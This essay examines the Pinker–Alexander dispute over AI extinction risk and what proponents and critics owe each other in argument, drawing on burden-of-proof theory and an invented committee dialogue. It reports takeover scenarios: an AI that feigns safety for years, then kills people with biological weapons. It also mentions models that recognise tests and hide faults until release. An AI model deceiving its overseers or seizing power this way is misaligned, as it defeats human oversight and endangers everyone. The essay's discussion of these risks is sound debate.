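Pinker opens his November essay with the extinction scene from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence pretends to be safe until researchers seem to have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

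This is a fairer target than the paperclip machine, because Alexander put his name to it. But the argument doesn't need most of the details that make the scene sound absurd. If the chemical spray that triggers the weapons couldn't work, the AI could use something else. The long deception is harder to replace, because people would presumably not let an AI build all those factories if they knew what it wanted. A critic who showed that no AI could keep up such a pretence for years, while people were looking for it, would weaken many other scenarios too. The factories also matter, because the AI waits until they let it do without people, which is how the story deals with Pinker's objection about electricity.

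Pinker also remarks that 2027 was only about six weeks away, and that the authors had called it their most likely year. They meant the year in which powerful AI arrives. In the passage he quotes, the killing comes in 2030. He does add that their median dates were somewhat later, which is important because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, will call 2027 the most likely year but still think there is an 80% chance that it will be another year.

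He treats Alexander's odds of extinction in a similar way. He reports them as between one in five and one in three, and notes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is funny, and it makes readers ask where the odds come from. Alexander owes them an answer. But a critic who calls a scenario preposterous is also claiming that it is very improbable, without giving a number. If he thinks one in five is far too high, he has some figure or range in mind, and readers could compare the two men's estimates more easily if Pinker gave his.

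### Whether Pinker should have accepted the debate

In refusing, Pinker wrote that staged debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs, make the speakers compete for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He says he has taken part in only one such debate, on whether humanity's best days lie ahead. His side won the vote, but that is very weak evidence about humanity's future.

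Alexander agreed with Pinker that debates are bad for finding the truth, but he wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Their disagreement was about whether a person who ridicules a view in public has to face somebody who holds it.

Alexander's demand has some merit, because an essayist can skip an awkward question more easily than a speaker on a stage, where everyone sees it happen. He had also never debated in public before, so he wasn't a practised performer looking for an easy win. But the obligation he describes is to defend a position in public, which a published letter can do. Pinker met it in September with four arguments and again in November with a very long essay. The audience vote would have added little. Soares's audience at Harvard became more worried after a talk and some questions, and another audience might well have become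 less worried after listening to Pinker for an hour.

It is also odd to demand that a critic accept a debate challenge. A challenge takes one post to issue but weeks of preparation to accept, just as a short objection takes much longer to answer than to make. A famous writer who accepted every challenge would have time for little else, so a refusal shows very little about the strength of anyone's arguments.

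The written exchange allowed much of what Alexander wanted. He quoted Pinker's old statements and answered them. Pinker headed the first part of his November essay "Really? Really?" and used the same method on "AI 2027". Unlike a live audience, readers could check the quotations. They could also see the method's weakness, which is that expressing disbelief at a sentence doesn't refute it.

Pinker has argued by correspondence before. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published their email discussion, which began with Hanania's article on whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Hanania says that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson changed his views quite a bit. He is only one reader, and both people he talked to were sceptics, but he could at least say what had changed his mind, and others could read it.

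Pinker also suggested that bets should be about predictions that somebody can verify, rather than about which speaker persuades an audience. That is a better idea than a debate, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the bets would have to be about earlier signs. The question about the trophies would have been a good one in 2022, and it took less than a year to settle. For the disputed premises, people might bet on whether testers will catch a leading model hiding its aims over several months of real work, or on how much of chip production will run without human labour by 2030.

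### What each supplied, and what readers got

In June, after somebody misread his beliefs about AI, Alexander listed them in *My AI Opinions* (2026) so that he could refer people to it. The list made him unusually easy to quote, and any proponent can write one without waiting for the others to agree. Pinker took the figure of one in five from the list and the figure of one in three from an older post, so the apparent range may partly reflect a change of mind.

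Pinker supplied a numbered list of objections, which popular critics seldom do. Swoboda and colleagues had to rebuild such arguments from interviews and opinion pieces. With Pinker's list, Alexander could reply to the objections in order, and readers can match each reply to its objection.

Alexander still wanted Pinker to acknowledge that every generation of models will be better than the last, and to answer for what he had said about people who worry about AI. Pinker was still pressing for explanations four days after his long essay. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast with Pinker, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates of extinction come from. Years earlier, others who warn of AI catastrophe had published answers to all three questions. Carlsmith's table, for instance, shows where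 his 5% estimate comes from. But Pinker was arguing with Alexander, whose 20% estimate need not have the same basis.

The writer Hollis Robbins judged the exchange in the voice of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated reason and self-interest. Robbins gives Pinker the win by two and a half points to one but says both men wasted their readers' time. The public, she writes, "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about. The two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Robbins's Rand says the real question is whether people are rational enough to control the machine, and she answers that of course they are.

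The piece is satire, and the scoring isn't serious. Robbins also makes the two sound closer than they are. She later reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. His opposition to a ban therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which is one of the premises in dispute. But the complaint about readers is fair. The two men have a specific disagreement about whether people will give machines control of the things machines now need people for. To find it, a reader had to get through well over an hour of prose, much of it about honour, duels and who had insulted whom.

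## What each side can reasonably require of the other

Scott Alexander thought Steven Pinker owed him a debate, and Pinker thought Alexander owed him some explanations. Such an obligation can arise in two ways. People who assert something owe reasons to the listeners they want to convince, and people who restrict or endanger others owe reasons to everyone they affect.

### Defending a claim when somebody asks

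In *A code of conduct for reasonable discussants* (2003), van Eemeren and Grootendorst propose that when people want to settle a disagreement by reasoning, one rule should be that anybody who takes a position must defend it if asked. Van Eemeren, in *The Opening Stage*, gives the example of Mr Geertsma, a former Dutch minister who said in 1981 that he suspected squatters of financing their protests with money from bank robberies. Thousands of them had travelled to Nijmegen by train and stayed for days, and he reasoned that the money had to come from somewhere. He admitted that he couldn't prove it and said that finding out wasn't his responsibility. Under the rule, it was his responsibility because he had made the accusation.

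The rule has two exceptions. Nobody has to repeat a defence to the same person if nothing has changed, and nobody has to argue with someone who won't commit to anything or keep to any rules. A speaker can also end the duty by withdrawing the claim. But answering one critic doesn't release the speaker from answering the next, so someone with thousands of critics has a practical reason to write the answer down and point to it.

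People often avoid the duty to defend a claim without openly refusing. They call the claim obvious, vouch for it personally, or word it so that no example can count against it. A person who says that Germans are "basically war-minded" can dismiss any number of peaceful Germans as superficial exceptions. A proponent who says that years of work on alignment have left them without hope is vouching for the claim personally, unless they also explain what the work showed. A critic who calls the case for AI risk absurd without giving a reason is treating its denial as obvious.

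People who deny a claim have to defend their position, unlike people who only doubt it. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) describes an argument between Eric, who wants to raise a speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour, and Peter, who wants to keep it. When Eric asks why it should stay at 120, Peter answers that Eric has to explain why it should change. Peter's refusal breaks the rule because he has taken a position too. Seventy Dutch school students judged dialogues of this kind and found such refusals unreasonable, though less so when the speaker was defending the existing arrangement or a common belief. They accepted refusals from people accused of something they couldn't disprove, such as cheating on a partner.

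When both people have a position, one of them has to defend theirs first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, would start with whoever departs from what the two already accept. If a host accuses a guest of dropping a vase and the guest denies it, the host goes first, but if the guest disputes the host's casual remark that a friend's train leaves at ten, the guest does. A warning that AI may kill everyone departs from what a sceptical listener accepts, so the proponent should normally start. This settles only the order, so Pinker, who has called most scenarios of doom preposterous, owes reasons for that even if Alexander speaks first.

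Van Eemeren and Grootendorst acknowledge that these rules have practical force only for people who accept them. A proponent who doesn't care whether critics are convinced can ignore the rules, but then can't complain when the critics remain unconvinced.

### How many objections need an answer

The philosopher Ralph Johnson thinks that an arguer must deal with objections as well as give reasons. *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (Johnson, 2001) describes this duty as widely understood. *Arguing Forever?* (Govier, 1997) illustrates Johnson's view with Canada's plan to sell a nuclear reactor to China. A complete case against the sale would also have to answer people who say that China will otherwise burn more coal, or that another country will sell it a reactor anyway. People who propose a pause in AI development face much the same objection, that other countries will go ahead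 anyway.

The philosopher Scott Aikin defends Johnson on the ground that an argument can't justify a listener in accepting its conclusion unless it deals with objections. This is plausible when the listener knows a good objection. A patient who has read that a drug damages the liver needs to hear about that risk, however well the doctor explains the drug's benefits.

Govier agrees that objections matter, but worries that answering them never ends. New objections may appear after an arguer has answered all the earlier ones. Each answer is also an argument that people can object to, and so is each reply to those objections. She therefore distinguishes an "Exhaustive Case", which answers every objection raised so far, from a "Good Case", which answers only the significant ones. As a rough guide, an objection is significant if it would defeat the argument or if the audience takes it seriously.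 Arguers should answer an objection the audience thinks is important, even if they find it silly themselves. They can also answer an objection by accepting it and changing their conclusion.

By this standard, proponents have to answer a common objection such as "we can always turn it off", but they don't have to answer every stranger on the internet. Govier gives the audience a say partly because arguers may be biased in their own favour. Many also struggle to think of objections. She cites interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and reoffending. Half couldn't state a single objection to their own view.

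Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, set a different standard. A speaker has to answer only the objections someone has raised, but must keep answering until the critic considers the answers thorough enough. That may suit two people who both want to reach agreement, but in a public dispute any stubborn critic could prevent the speaker from ever meeting the standard. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser do count it as a fault to repeat a question that has had a satisfactory answer, but this helps only if both sides agree that the answer was satisfactory. Govier's Good Case is the better standard for arguments about AI risk, because a proponent can meet it even if the critic remains unconvinced.

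### Restricting people and endangering them

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a democratic government has to justify its use of power, and shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't think estimates of extinction risk are reliable enough to justify such limits, because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor an established theory to base them on.

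Their argument explains why proponents owe their critics most when they want laws, since a law also binds people who don't share their beliefs about AI. Applied strictly, though, the principle would block almost any policy on AI, including letting companies carry on, because reasonable people also reject the belief that this is safe.

Both sides can owe an explanation even if, as a defender of the principle could argue, a government needs to justify only what it forbids and not what it allows. Suppose a man wants to light a bonfire in a dry summer and his neighbour asks the council to forbid it. The neighbour should explain why the man ought to give up his bonfire, and the man should explain what he will do if the wind changes, because the sparks could land on other people's roofs. He should explain this even if he never said the fire was safe.

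The rule that people must defend their claims wouldn't apply to someone who has made no claims, or to an AI company that built a dangerous system and said nothing about safety. The company would still owe the public reasons, because it exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to. A critic who is helping to build the technology owes the public reasons for the same reason, even if that person has only asked questions in the debate.

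People sometimes try to settle such disputes by favouring the status quo. The nineteenth-century bishop Richard Whately held that "he who demands a change should show a cause for it". Van Eemeren and Houtlosser cite him, but point out that people often disagree about what the status quo is. They would disagree here, because each side can say that the other is demanding a change, since a ban on superintelligence would change the law and a superintelligence would change nearly everything else.

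Both sides should therefore justify what they propose, and a proposal needs more justification the more people it affects and the harder it would be to undo. This applies the prudential burden from the discussion of Cowen to both sides. A six-month pause needs less support than a fifty-year ban, and a slightly better chatbot needs less than a system that could run its own chip factories.

### Whether a loose group can owe anything

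Proponents can object that they are not a single group and have no spokesperson. In Govier's reactor example, one person may oppose the sale to China because they fear another Chernobyl, and another because of the Chinese government's human rights record. Govier treats these as different positions, although both people want to stop the sale. An engineer who proves that the reactor is safe has answered only the first person, and neither opponent has done anything wrong.

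A loose group can't decide what it believes or withdraw a mistake, so it can't owe critics a canonical statement. But anyone who has spoken should answer for what they said: an author for a book, an organisation for its official position, and signatories for the text they signed. The same duty applies to people who borrow the group's authority. A campaigner who says that hundreds of experts are worried should be able to say what those experts agree on, because some may put the risk at 2% and others at 90%.

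Proponents can also object, correctly, that different readers need different arguments. The rules of discussion allow for this, since two people argue from what they both already accept. A surgeon, for example, describes the same operation differently to a patient and to an anaesthetist. Proponents therefore don't owe everyone the same text, but they still owe an answer to each reader who asks, and they must keep those answers consistent. A proponent who tells engineers that the danger depends on a sudden jump in ability can't tell economists that it doesn't.

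Another worry is that critics will attack a summary for what it leaves out. If a hotel's one-page fire plan doesn't show the extinguishers, an inspector shouldn't fail the hotel for having none without checking the building. But if the plan shows a single staircase because the hotel has only one, the inspector has found a real fault. Likewise, a critic who refutes a step that a summary states correctly has refuted part of the argument. Proponents still have a duty to summarise, despite the risk of unfair attacks. They should say what is missing and where to find it, and critics should look there before announcing a refutation.

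### What makes a demand fair

A critic who simply asks for "the argument" may be impossible to satisfy, because any answer can turn out to be the wrong kind. A fair demand passes four tests:

- It names the conclusion. The case for a 5% risk is different from the case for near-certain extinction.
- It says what would count as meeting it, so that the critic can't ask for premises and then complain that the list isn't a journal article.
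- It allows for evidence that isn't deductive, such as experiments on today's systems. Few claims about the future follow from premises that everybody accepts.
- It commits the critic to name the premise they reject, or the weakest piece of evidence if the case is cumulative.

The table applies these tests to three demands from 2023.

| Who asked | Named the conclusion | Said what would meet the demand | Allowed for evidence that isn't deductive | Promised a specific reply |
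|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Yes, a risk above 10% this century | Yes, the best article or set of articles | Yes | Yes, a rebuttal, preferably of direct quotations |
| Chalmers | Yes, AGI ruin | Yes, preferably premises and a conclusion | Unclear | No, but he later asked about particular premises |
| Cowen | Roughly, the end of the world | Partly, a mathematical model compared with data | Only as part of a model | Partly, a discussion of the assumptions |

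Barnett's demand is the fairest, although nobody could give him a text that was both up to date and complete. A demand can be fair even if no single person has a duty to meet all of it. Cowen's demand would have been fairer if he had said what he would accept for steps that had no data yet.

Proponents, in turn, should say which version of the argument they endorse, including how likely they think a catastrophe is and under what conditions. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser recommend stating a claim's exact limits at the start, because the speaker then has to defend only the claim within those limits. Critics who later exaggerate the claim are attacking a straw man.

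Proponents should also date and explain their revisions. A critic who has spent a month on the old version needs to know whether the author changed it because of the criticism. Carlsmith dated his higher estimate but said little about why he raised it.

Finally, proponents should answer the strongest objection. Since they may not be the best people to choose it, they can ask several critics which objection is strongest and answer the one they name most often.

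### A formal code for research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a stricter version of such duties in eight principles. Researchers should work openly, report failures and conflicts of interest, claim no more than their evidence supports, and get independent checks. They should also preserve their data and code, invite people to try to break their results, keep a list of what they don't know, and tell decision-makers what a result does and doesn't imply.

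Not every claim has to meet all eight.

| Kind of claim | What Navaie asks for |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Findings meant to steer research | Plan the analysis in advance, report failures, give others what they need to repeat the work |
| Claims that a method makes catastrophe less likely | Get an independent check, report attempts to break the result, examine the uncertainties |
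| Claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy | Meet all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information |

Navaie mainly addresses claims that an AI system or method is safe. These need unusually strong evidence, because a mistake could be irreversible and a system might hide its faults during testing. Developers would therefore bear much of the burden of proof. But the strictest level also covers research claims used to justify governance decisions. A proponent can speculate in a blog post if they label it as such, but would have to meet a much higher standard before using the same idea to argue for a ban.

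Some of the principles fit the AI risk case poorly. Navaie discusses a version of the argument by Alex Flint with four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated development for profit makes the danger worse, and it is prudent to take precautions. Navaie finds this a compelling reason to take the risk seriously, but points out that Flint doesn't say how researchers should justify their claims about safety, which the code is meant to do.

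Applying the code to Flint's own premises would be harder. Historians could check the claim about shifts in power, but no laboratory can repeat a forecast about this century. The closest thing to an independent check is probably the outside review of Carlsmith's report.

Existing research on alignment also falls well short of the code. Navaie checked ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. One person judged all ten, and the sample is so small that as many as a quarter of such papers could cite one. Navaie presents the code as a proposal that still needs testing, and admits that a company adopting it alone could fall behind its competitors.

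The code also covers one good reason for not answering a critic in full, which is that a detailed account of how an AI could start a pandemic might help a person start one. Navaie would let researchers withhold such material if a committee that included somebody independent of the study approved. A public record would give the members' names, the kind of material withheld and when they would reconsider. Critics still couldn't read the material, but they would know that it existed and who had decided to withhold it.

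### A campaigner and an economist

Here is an invented exchange in six turns. Mira campaigns for a law that would ban superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, and Tom is an economist who advises a parliamentary committee. Mira tells the committee that it should support the ban because a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. She has made one claim about the danger and another about the law, and she has to defend both if asked.

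Tom replies that he has no view on the danger yet. He asks for the steps that lead to "probably", with a rough probability for each, and says indirect evidence is fine. He promises to say which step he doubts most. This is a fair demand, and Tom has no position to defend.

Mira answers that there is a 70% chance that the system would have dangerous goals, a 70% chance that nobody would notice in time if it did, and an 80% chance that it could then kill everyone. She gives a short reason for each figure. This meets Tom's request, so he should now keep his promise.

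Tom points out that Mira's figures multiply to 39%, which is less than "probably" implies. He also says people would notice in time, because developers test their systems and small accidents would come before large ones. He has named a premise and given reasons for rejecting it, which is enough for now. But he has also taken a position, so she can ask him to defend it.

Mira withdraws "probably" and says "about 40%" instead. She then answers Tom's objection by saying that a system that recognises a test could behave well until its release, and she describes an experiment in which a model did something similar. She has now done enough on the danger. She doesn't have to deal with objections that Tom hasn't raised and the committee doesn't care about.

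Tom finds the experiment interesting but thinks there is only a 20% chance that nobody would notice in time. With Mira's other figures, that makes the total about 11%. He says he would raise his figure if testers repeatedly missed such behaviour in systems already in use. He too has done enough, without having to agree with her, because he has said what he rejects, why, and what would change his mind.

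If Tom had ended by asking for proof again, he would have been ignoring Mira's answer. If Mira had responded to his first question by telling him to prove that superintelligence was safe, she would have been shifting the burden of proof.

They haven't settled what the law should be. Mira still has to show that a ban would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. If Tom advises the committee to let companies carry on, he has to explain why people who never agreed to it should accept an 11% chance of being killed if one of those companies succeeds.
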